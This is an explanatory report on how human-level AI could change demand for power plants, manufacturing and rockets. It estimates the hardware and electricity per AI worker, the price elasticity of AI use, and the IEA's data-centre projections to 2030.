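# Effects of advanced AI on demand for energy, manufacturing and space launch capacity

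## Why human-level AI may or may not need power plants, factories and rockets

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) affects demand for energy, manufacturing and space launch capacity. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which consume electricity. AI may also change how much the rest of the economy produces and what equipment it uses. Forecasts of these effects differ most over human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Some researchers and investors expect it within a few years, and others not for decades. They also disagree about how much machinery it would need.

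Power plants, factories and rockets are capital goods, which are things people make in order to produce other things. Turbines, machine tools and robots are also capital goods. Capital intensity is the value of the capital goods needed for each unit of yearly output. A power station that costs $1 billion and sells $200 million of electricity a year has a capital intensity of five, while a consultancy with $10 million of offices and computers and $100 million of yearly fees has one of 0.1. Lead time is the time from ordering an asset to its first output. Heavy assets tend to have both a high capital intensity and a long lead time, so the buyer commits a large sum years before the first revenue and then needs many more years of revenue to recover it, during which time AI can change a great deal.

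### The 20-watt brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a computer monitor. Advait Madhavan, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology quoted by IFLScience, estimates that it performs the equivalent of a billion billion operations a second. Other estimates are far lower, but the rough wattage is well established. Human cognitive work is therefore possible at a very small physical scale, here meaning the hardware and power an AI system needs to do a given amount of work.

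An AI worker, meaning one running copy of an AI that does the work of one person at human speed, would use about 175 kilowatt-hours a year if it ran nonstop at 20 watts. That is about $18 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Eight billion AI workers, one for every person alive, would draw 160 gigawatts. This is less than 2% of humanity's present energy use, which the researcher Carl Shulman puts on the scale of 10 trillion watts in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin. Someone who expects such efficient AI soon could reasonably question the need for more power plants.

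Yet many people who expect human-level AI soon invest in heavy assets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, told his investors in November 2026 to expect full superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in 2028, as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The fund's largest private holding is the AI developer Anthropic, but 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, also lists the memory-chip makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and the data-centre company Fluidstack. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, uses a passage from the New Yorker to explain what financiers call the "Leopold trade", which means buying companies that supply data centres and betting against software companies that AI threatens. AI developers are building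 heavy assets too. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, whose fleet is nearing 1.44 million AI chips, is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online, according to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. A plant of that size produces as much power as 60 million human brains use.

The fund's returns are poor evidence for or against the strategy. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, when its bets on AI stocks with borrowed money went wrong, but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Timing partly explains such investments. An Nvidia H100, a chip that Shulman considers comparable to the brain in raw computation, draws up to 700 watts, and an investor can profit from an electricity shortage in 2027 without believing that it will last. But some people expect demand for heavy assets to keep growing even after AI becomes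 efficient, because of how they think cheap AI would affect demand for computing and the rest of the economy.

### Three ways AI changes demand

AI uses heavy assets such as power plants, factories and rockets as inputs to computing. The total power it needs is the number of AI workers multiplied by the power each one uses. A smaller physical scale lowers the power per worker, but it also makes each worker cheaper to run, so customers may want more of them. Economists call this rise in use the rebound effect. If the power per worker falls fiftyfold and the number of workers rises fiftyfold, electricity demand stays the same. If the number of workers rises further, demand grows.

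Shulman expects a very large rebound. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. An AI worker with comparable skills, running all 8,760 hours of the year, would use $18 of electricity to do work that would cost about $876,000 at that wage. Because the work would be worth so much more than it cost to run the AI, companies would rush to make chips and use them for the most lucrative work. Competition from billions of AI workers would push the $100 wage down, so the calculation fits the start of this rush better than later stages.

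Past demand for computing is also a reason for caution. By Shulman's rough figure, each doubling of the world's computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. As machines did more arithmetic, each additional calculation became less valuable because the rest of the economy had not grown to match. Shulman thinks this ratio will rise to one or more as AI learns the full range of human tasks, since doubling the number of AI workers would then resemble doubling the population. Whether it does is the main uncertainty in any long-run forecast of computing demand. The physical limits are distant. Harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 brain equivalents each. Near that level, waste heat would begin to warm the planet dangerously, and Shulman expects this to create pressure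 to move computing and industry into space, which would require rockets.

AI can also raise or automate production across the economy, and a larger economy needs more power plants and factories even if its AI workers draw very little power. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is Binder's term for human-level AI.) Today a country gains little from doubling its factories, because it has no second workforce to staff them. If AI can run robots, factories can make the workforce too, because the chips and robots that replace workers are, in Binder's words, "simply more capital goods". A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

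Binder uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly once a year. The calculation bears on the 20-watt puzzle because chips and robots make up so small a share of that economy's output that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow its growth. Most of the equipment would be in places like steelworks, machine shops and power stations, and making AI workers more efficient would not reduce the steel needed to build a bridge. The result holds only if automation reaches physical work, so it offers little support to an investor who expects AI to do only computer work.

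Finally, AI can make existing assets obsolete by making better or cheaper ones. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and whose capacity could double in a matter of weeks. Nobody has built such a system, and the speed depends on having the robots. But if anything like it is possible, the world could use far more electricity than now while the owner of an older power station goes bankrupt. In chips too, total demand can rise while a particular asset loses value. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner expects AI and robots to speed up the growth of computing from 2028, but Dina reports that he also expects Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to lose its advantage over competitors.

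### A gas plant as an example

As a rough illustration, suppose a 500-megawatt gas plant costs $1 billion and earns $80 million a year after fuel and running costs. Ignoring interest, the plant would recover its cost in twelve and a half years in ordinary times.

Once human-level AI arrives, the plant could power 500,000 AI workers at 1,000 watts each, or 25 million at 20 watts each. More efficient AI therefore reduces computing demand for the plant's electricity only if customers want fewer than fifty times as many AI workers at the lower cost. Robot makers, smelters and construction sites also start to bid for the same electricity. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, because the sector is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand, and then doubles again in another two. This example assumes that the scarcity triples the plant's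 earnings to $240 million a year. Binder thinks that gas could fuel growth for much longer than oil could, but that an economy unwilling to burn fossil fuels would replace them with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. The example therefore also assumes that cheap solar power ends the plant's earnings after five years of boom.

A plant already running when the boom begins earns $1.2 billion before it closes, more than it cost. A plant ordered on the first day of the boom, with a lead time of three years, starts up in time for only the last two good years and earns $480 million, less than half its cost. Both owners were right that AI would raise demand for electricity. The size of the AI worker did not determine either outcome, because it affects only the computing part of demand, where the rebound may cancel or outweigh its effect.

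### Five things a forecast must state

"Human-level AI by 2030" doesn't give enough information to decide whether to order a power plant. Epoch AI suggests making predictions about futuristic technology by defining the technology concretely, writing down explicit assumptions about AI, and then estimating the time or resources required. The same procedure works for investments. For an investment in heavy assets, the assumptions have to cover five things.

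The answer depends partly on when AGI arrives, and Binder remarks that no one knows whether that will be 2030 or 2050. If it arrives in 2050, a gas plant ordered at the end of 2026 will have recovered its cost by about 2042, so its owner can ignore AGI. If it arrives in 2030, nearly all of the plant's return depends on the boom and what follows it. Forecasters should also say what their date refers to, since Aschenbrenner's 2028 is for superintelligence, while Binder's growth calculation assumes neither superintelligence nor any new technology.

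The forecaster then needs a figure for the hardware and power per AI worker. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can replace a remote employee while running on a single H100. The figure is of little use without the number of copies and their speed, because a copy that works a hundred times faster than a person counts as a hundred AI workers. A machine that runs all year also works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

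How much of the production effect an investor can count on depends on whether robots come with human-level AI. Binder argues that they do, because an AI able to do every remote job must already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so capable machines existed long before capable software. Robots are also fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. This is a good argument that robots will follow human-level AI, but it is weaker on whether they will follow immediately. The systems Binder describes can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are simpler tasks than wiring a substation. Binder's model also starts with almost no robots and takes a few years to reach production of tens of millions.

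The speed at which firms adopt AI is easy to overlook, but it matters to the owners of power plants. Binder calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over the date, which seems right for the long-run size of the economy. But a two-year delay would have doubled the earnings of the gas plant that was ordered too late. Adoption also depends on permission to build. Rich countries often restrict new power plants and factories. Shulman concedes that the cost is significant, but he expects some governments to waive the rules when the gains are large enough, much as the United Arab Emirates allowed Dubai to be built rapidly. If he is right, the location of an asset could matter as much as its type.

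The last item is whether any tasks will still require people. In Binder's example, people must still do one task in twenty. Workers replaced by machines in the other nineteen can move to that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This assumes the displaced workers can learn the task quickly. If it takes ten years of training, the shortage arrives much sooner. It also matters which tasks still require people. Shulman doubts that even childcare will, given a robot nanny that is always awake and never loses patience. The answer hardly matters to someone investing in turbines, because relying on human nannies would not slow the construction of power stations. A rule that only people may approve grid connections would slow it.

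With these five assumptions, an investor can work from the forecast to the asset. Multiplying the hardware and power per AI worker by a plausible number of workers gives the electricity that data centres need, and from this the investor can estimate orders for turbines, transformers and chips. To estimate the effect on the wider economy, the investor has to choose an economic model, because models of automation differ on how far machines can replace people. The choice determines the estimates of how fast factories and power supply could grow once machines do all the work, and of how much cargo anyone would pay to launch into orbit. It makes sense only after these steps to price an asset that may outlive its market, to check the scenarios behind popular strategies such as the "HALO" trade in companies with hard-to-replace physical assets, and to match investments to forecasts.

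## How much hardware and power one AI worker needs

An AI system uses computation in two stages. Its developer first trains a model by adjusting billions of internal values, called parameters, until the model does its tasks well. Training happens once and takes the same amount of electricity however many customers later use the model. The developer then runs copies of the model, which use electricity for every hour they work. To estimate power demand from a forecast of human-level AI, an investor has to estimate the two stages separately.

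### Training once and running by the hour

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve about 40% of that. Training with 10^26 operations would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, it would use a little under 100 gigawatt-hours. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts of power.

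Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's estimates, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model trained with the most computation, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, although about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate. Training it on H100s would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Even this is small beside the electricity for running a large workforce. About 38 million AI workers would match the hours of everyone who works in the United States. Divided among them, the 10^26-operation training run comes to 2.6 kilowatt-hours each, which one H100 and its share of the server and cooling use in less than two hours. Long-run demand therefore depends mostly on running, and a simple formula gives the average power:

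average power = (hours of work a year ÷ 8,760) × chips per copy × watts per chip ÷ speed

The term in brackets is the number of AI workers, and speed is measured relative to a person's. Most of the disagreement is about how many chips each copy needs, with estimates differing by a factor of a million.

### Estimates from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, may be enough for human-level AI. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one once every one to ten seconds. Byrnes estimates a total of 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second, and treats 10^14 operations a second as a very cautious upper limit on what the AI would need. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card that draws up to 450 watts, runs at roughly that speed. Byrnes thinks the true requirement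 is lower because the brain may use a hundred neurons for something that a programmer could write as one short piece of code.

Memory is a harder problem. The card holds 24 gigabytes, but storing one byte per synapse would take at least 100,000 gigabytes. Byrnes argues that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 because, for example, one working connection may need ten neighbouring synapses, and a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

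Critics object that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense arithmetic, in which nearly every number is nonzero. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense simulation would need about 10^17 operations a second, most of them multiplying by zero. The chip must also fetch the strength of each connection from memory before using it. Simulating one brain would mean moving about 10^14 bytes a second, and a 4090 can move about 10^12, so it would take about a hundred cards. Running many copies together eases the memory limit, because a chip can fetch each connection strength once and use it for every copy. But AI workers that each learned different things on the job would lose much of this advantage, because they would no longer share the same parameters.

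The amount of hardware an AI worker needs depends mainly on whether it has to reproduce the brain's wiring or only needs a program that does the same work. Language models support the second view. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas do for a roughly comparable amount of processing. The comparison was weak at the time because GPT-3 wrote much worse than a competent person, but later models have closed most of that gap.

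Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least a million times Byrnes's limit. They give an 80% chance that an AI's requirement lies within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, and expect hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. Combining these estimates, they give a 16% chance that running an AI will cost less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work by 2043, assuming that the necessary algorithms exist.

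The table converts these estimates into H100s at 10^15 operations a second and 1.4 kilowatts each, with electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. It also includes Advait Madhavan's figure of 10^18 operations.

| Estimate | Operations a second | H100s per AI worker | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10^14 | 0.1 | 140 W | 1.4 cents |
| One H100 | 10^15 | 1 | 1.4 kW | 14 cents |
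| Dense simulation of the brain | 10^17 | 100 | 140 kW | $14 |
| Madhavan's figure for the brain | 10^18 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | $140 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, lower figure | 10^20 | 100,000 | 140 MW | $14,000 |

The last row uses a pessimistic estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain. At that efficiency, one AI worker would need 2 megawatts, which would cost $200 an hour in electricity alone.

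At the lower end of the table, customers have little reason to care how much power an AI worker uses. Byrnes points out that a chip using a thousand times as much energy as a brain would cost only $2 an hour to power. The chip usually costs more than its electricity. An H100 bought for $30,000 and used nonstop for five years costs 68 cents an hour, compared with 14 cents for its power. A company choosing between an AI worker that draws 20 watts and one that draws 1,400 might barely notice the difference on its bill, but the second would need seventy times as much generating capacity.

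### Estimates from today's systems

In its essay, Epoch AI assumes that a remote worker could run on a single H100 as a way to think about future technology, but it offers no evidence that one chip is enough. Today's largest models do not fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Operators spread each model across many chips, which together serve many users at once, so the hardware per worker is the number of chips divided by the number of copies they run at the same time.

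In a discussion of Anthropic's training figures on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each parameter takes about two operations per token, so an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could produce roughly 440 tokens a second. If 50 tokens a second were enough to keep up with a person, one chip's worth of hardware would run almost nine copies, at about 160 watts each. Memory limits and long documents would raise the power needed per copy. This rough calculation shows that the one-chip assumption is reasonable for present systems, but the Opus 4 models cannot do everything a person can, so it does not settle what human-level AI will need.

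The same approach undermines the highest estimates. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If each copy needed 10^20 operations a second, all of OpenAI's chips could run 17 copies. If each copy needed 2 megawatts, they could run about 1,200. OpenAI serves far more users than that at any moment, with models that do expert-level work in mathematics and programming. Brain simulation therefore no longer looks like the natural starting point for an estimate, although a defender of the high estimates could reply that the remaining human skills are the ones that need the most computing power.

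Some of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed about learning is also out of date. They doubted that AI would quickly acquire skills that people learn through years of step-by-step feedback, and thought this would require new ways to simulate tasks or practise them in parallel. Developers now routinely train models in these ways. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

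Their argument about chips has held up better. The physics of transistors still limits energy efficiency, and it is too early to test a 15-year limit on hardware progress. Their definition is also more demanding than human-level AI, because it covers nearly all valuable work, including jobs that need robots. On manufacturing, they thought that about 100,000 silicon wafers would be easy to produce and a billion nearly impossible. A wafer holds about 60 chips of the H100's size, so 38 million chips would take roughly 630,000 wafers, which is much closer to the amount they considered easy.

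### How fast the requirements fall

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly this happens. They first used the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then described each model's capability with an equation:

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

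The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across families of models, each trained by a single developer in the same way at different sizes. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

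The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold fall each year, LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. The equation also assumes that better algorithms help small and large models equally, but many help large ones more. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, might save 10% in a small training run but make a large one four times as efficient. Gains from giant training runs may therefore not carry over fully to AI meant to run on very little hardware.

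The power each AI worker needs may fall more slowly than the computation used for training. Training computation depends on the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, while the computation per token depends only on size. If training computation falls sixfold each year and developers shrink the model and the data equally, the model becomes about 2.4 times smaller each year (the square root of six). At that rate, getting from 1.4 kilowatts to 20 watts, a seventyfold reduction, would take almost five years. It would take a little over two years if the whole sixfold saving carried over to running the model. Better chips would shorten both times.

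Kaplan's evidence from inside Anthropic fits with rapid progress in algorithms. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in AI capability in recent years. 机器之心 reports that, in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

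The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, but it covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones used more. Developers have kept using more computation even as the amount needed for a given capability has fallen. The training computation of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Growth has been uneven, however. Each main GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI stayed well below that in 2025, then came close with GPT-6 Astra a year later.

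### Why computation is still scarce

Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Training a finished model uses only a small part of the computing a developer buys. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for about 70 such runs. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but 机器之心 also lists experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which is training material that AI produces.

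Researchers need experiments to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. If AI systems increase research labour tenfold and computing stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5 times. If computing also increases tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold. AI that automates research therefore makes each research chip more valuable. The exact exponents are a modelling choice, but Tadepalli's main point depends only on labour and computing each limiting what the other can achieve.

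Customers can also use more computation to get better answers, for example by letting a model reason for longer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) describes how some recent models keep improving as they use more computation, well beyond the most they used on any task in training. So the number of chips per copy is partly the customer's choice. A company might give an AI worker one chip for routine accounting and a hundred for designing a drug.

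### The US workforce as an example

About 165 million people are employed in the United States. At 2,000 hours a year each, they provide 330 billion hours of work. An AI worker running all year provides 8,760 hours, so about 38 million AI workers could match that total. With one H100 each, at 1.4 kilowatts per worker, they would draw 53 gigawatts and use about 460 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of US electricity. At 20 watts each, they would draw 0.75 gigawatts, less than SpaceXAI's new 1.2-gigawatt power plant can supply.

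The inputs are fairly realistic. The number of workers is close to actual US employment. Two thousand hours is 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The real average is nearer 1,800, and using it would lower the result to 47 gigawatts. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and adding 10% for cooling and power losses gives 1.4 kilowatts. The 20-watt case allows nothing for servers or cooling, and doubling it to include them would give 1.5 gigawatts. The least realistic input is the share of work that AI takes over, because many Americans do physical jobs that human-level AI could not do without robots.

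| Case | Average power | Electricity a year |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 per copy at human speed | 53 GW | 460 TWh |
| One H100 per copy at ten times human speed | 5.3 GW | 46 TWh |
| Eight H100s per copy at human speed | 420 GW | 3,700 TWh |
| One H100 per copy, busy half the time | 69 GW | 600 TWh |
| 20 watts per AI worker | 0.75 GW | 6.6 TWh |

Running AI workers faster reduces the total hardware and power needed only if the extra speed comes from the same hardware. A copy that needs ten chips to work ten times as fast as a copy on one chip uses the same electricity per hour of human-equivalent work. In practice it may use more, because operators often speed up each copy by running fewer copies together on a chip.

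Idle time increases the number of chips needed more than it increases electricity use. If chips are busy half the time, the same work needs 75 million of them. The table assumes an idle chip draws 30% of full power, so electricity use rises by only 30%. But if all the chips are busy at once, as they might be during US office hours, they draw 105 gigawatts, and the grid has to be able to supply that peak.

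The first human-level AI system would need more hardware and power per copy than later ones, a difference people often overlook. Suppose the first system needs eight H100s per copy. Chips and electricity would cost about $6.60 an hour, so many employers would want it immediately. Matching the US workforce would take 420 gigawatts at first. Three years later, it would take 29 gigawatts if the hardware per copy fell 2.4-fold each year, or only 2 if it fell sixfold each year. An investor who assumed 20 watts per copy from the first day would underestimate early demand by a factor of 560. But by the time power plants ordered for the first system open, the same work may need only a small fraction of their output.

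Those figures also assume there will be only as many AI workers as people. This is another common error, because it ignores the rebound in demand as AI becomes more efficient. Anthropic's yearly spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion in late 2026, while algorithms were improving quickly. Anthropic was also winning customers and building better models, so the increase does not measure the rebound alone, but greater efficiency did not make the company buy less computing.

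In the early years, the supply of chips could keep the number of AI workers well below the number of human workers. One H100 for each of the 38 million AI workers would be about 22 times the computing power that OpenAI has disclosed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate, it would take almost three and a half years to reach that level.

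## Estimating electricity demand from data centres

The US workforce example fixed the number of AI workers first and then calculated their power. In practice, customers decide how much AI to use, and the price affects their decision. A forecast of electricity demand therefore needs an estimate of use as well as one of efficiency. A simple identity connects them:

electricity used = number of tasks × energy per task

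A task is anything a customer asks an AI system to do, such as answering a question, making a video or doing an hour of an accountant's work. The identity leaves out the energy used for training. Engineers can measure the energy per task, although companies publish little about it. The number of tasks is much harder to predict.

### The rebound condition

The price elasticity of use measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is 1, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1%. If it is 0.5, use rises by about half a percent. Suppose that the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, and that the price of a task falls by a factor of k. Customers then use k^e times as many tasks. If the energy per task has also fallen by a factor of k, total electricity use changes by a factor of:

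k^e ÷ k = k^(e − 1)

Electricity use therefore rises only if the elasticity, e, is greater than 1. Economists call this outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. If e is between 0 and 1, rebound offsets only part of the saving. For example, if e is 0.5 and the price falls tenfold, customers run 3.2 times as many tasks, but electricity use still falls by 68%.

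The table applies the formula to the US workforce example, starting with 38 million AI workers at 1,400 watts each. It assumes that the power and price per worker both fall seventyfold, which brings the power to 20 watts per worker.

| Price elasticity | AI workers after the fall | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 million | 0.75 GW |
| 0.5 | 320 million | 6.4 GW |
| 1 | 2.7 billion | 53 GW |
| 1.25 | 7.7 billion | 150 GW |
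| 1.5 | 22 billion | 450 GW |

Every row describes the same technology, so someone who forecasts AI's efficiency perfectly can still misjudge power demand by a factor of several hundred. Investors who sold shares in power companies in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap model, were in effect assuming a low elasticity.

Carl Shulman's rough figure of a fifth of a doubling in revenue for each doubling of computing gives one estimate of the elasticity e. It means that revenue grew in proportion to quantity^0.2. Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so price fell in proportion to quantity^(−0.8), which gives an elasticity of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The true figure is probably lower, because the world economy was growing at the same time and would have bought more computing even at constant prices. Shulman expects the ratio of one-fifth to rise, which would raise the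 elasticity. A ratio of one-half would imply an elasticity of 2, and nine-tenths would imply 10.

### Whether price follows energy use

The formula assumes that the price of a task falls as fast as the energy it uses. This is reasonable when better software lets a chip finish the task in a tenth of the time, because the chip and electricity costs of the task then fall together. It is a poor assumption when a new chip only saves power. If a new chip matched an H100's speed and purchase price but drew a tenth of the power, the hourly cost of the chip and its electricity would fall from 82 cents to 69, or about 15%. Electricity use would stay the same only if the price elasticity of demand were almost 14.

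Other parts of a data centre are expensive too. Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in April 2026, puts the capital cost of the most advanced AI data centres at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. Electricity is therefore only a small part of what customers pay for.

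Forecasters can account for prices falling by less than energy use per task. If cutting energy per task by a factor of k lowers the price by a factor of only k^s, the number of tasks rises by a factor of k^(se), where e is the price elasticity of demand, expressed as a positive number. Total electricity use then grows only if e is greater than 1 ÷ s. For example, if energy per task falls tenfold and the price falls fivefold, s is about 0.7, and electricity use grows only if e exceeds about 1.43.

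Recent figures suggest that the price per task has fallen more slowly than the energy used per task. If both had fallen at the same rate, customers' spending would have grown as fast as electricity use, since both depend on the number of tasks. But the major AI providers reported a fivefold rise in revenue over a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarises the April report, while electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by about 50% in 2025. Revenue per unit of electricity therefore roughly tripled. The comparison is imperfect because these data centres also train models and serve other companies, and some customers moved from free to paid services. Still, the result is consistent with a market in which chips are scarce and sellers can keep part of the savings.

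Customers also want more AI when it gets better, even if the price stays the same. This increases electricity use separately from the rebound effect. If better abilities multiply use by g at a constant price, electricity use changes by a factor of g × k^(e − 1). With a tenfold fall in price (k = 10) and an elasticity of 0.5 (e = 0.5), better abilities would have to multiply use by a little over three to keep electricity demand from falling. As AI goes from helping employees to replacing them, g could easily matter more than e.

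### How fast energy per task is falling

The energy an AI system uses for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Google reported that its median energy per text prompt fell 33-fold over the 12 months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. OpenAI put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about as much energy as a human brain, running at 20 watts, uses in a minute.

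Better algorithms and chips explain only part of this. Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. They also calculate that leading AI chips have done 30% to 40% more work per watt each year. Together, these cut the energy needed for a given level of performance about 3.8-fold a year. The rest must come from other changes, such as smaller specialised models, less precise arithmetic, grouping users' requests and keeping chips busier.

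Some of these savings have a ceiling. An operator can't keep a chip busy more than 100% of the time. A data centre that uses 1.6 units of electricity for each unit that reaches its computers can save a quarter of its electricity by getting down to 1.2, but after that there is little left to save.

Forecasters should therefore be careful about extending the tenfold annual rate. Over five years, it would cut energy per task by a factor of 100,000. If electricity use tripled over the same period, customers would have to be doing 300,000 times as many tasks of the same kind. At 3.8-fold a year, energy per task would fall about 800-fold, and the number of tasks would have to rise 2,400-fold. Even a 2,400-fold rise is hard to imagine for text queries, so a forecast of rising electricity use depends on customers giving AI much larger tasks.

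### The IEA's projection to 2030

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In its central projection, the IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centres, which hold large numbers of specialised AI chips, would use about 465 TWh of that, roughly three times as much as in 2025. This increase would account for about two-thirds of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

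The IEA's central projection implies that growth will slow sharply. Tripling in five years means growing by about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, they would use more than 1,100 TWh in 2030. The projected 465 TWh is an average of 53 gigawatts, enough to power 38 million AI workers with one H100 each. All the world's AI-focused data centres could then match the hours of the US workforce, but would have no electricity left for training, video or chat. Anyone who expects human-level AI to spread quickly before 2030 has to assume that it will need less hardware, that data centres will grow faster than the IEA expects, or that a shortage of computing will hold it back.

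The IEA's model, which Spencer and Singh describe, starts from the number of servers manufacturers ship to data centres rather than from tasks. The model takes shipments for the next five years from computer industry forecasts, and its most important input is the number of AI chips. In the central projection, yearly shipments of these chips grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. In 2030, manufacturers ship about 20 gigawatts of AI servers. As a rough illustration, if those servers ran at 60% of their maximum power on average, and cooling and other equipment added 20%, that one year's shipments would need about 126 TWh annually.

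Projecting electricity demand from server shipments works well for the near term, because servers must be built before they can use electricity, and the factories that will make the next few years' chips are mostly running or under construction. But this method doesn't test the rebound condition. More efficient software lowers the projection only if companies respond by buying fewer servers or running them less. The elasticity depends on the judgement of the people who forecast shipments, and they may not have considered human-level AI at all. The projection also leaves out the extra energy the rest of the economy would use if AI made it grow faster.

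Spencer and Singh kept the four cases from the IEA's 2025 report on AI:

- The Base Case is the central projection.
- The Lift-Off Case assumes that customers adopt AI faster and that suppliers gradually overcome shortages. In the 2025 report, electricity use tripled by 2030 in this case, but Spencer and Singh now think that shortages will keep it closer to the Base Case for the next few years.
- The Headwinds Case assumes slower adoption, disappointing profits and delays in getting power.
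- The High Efficiency Case keeps demand for AI the same as in the Base Case but assumes smaller models, better software and possibly more computing on personal devices.

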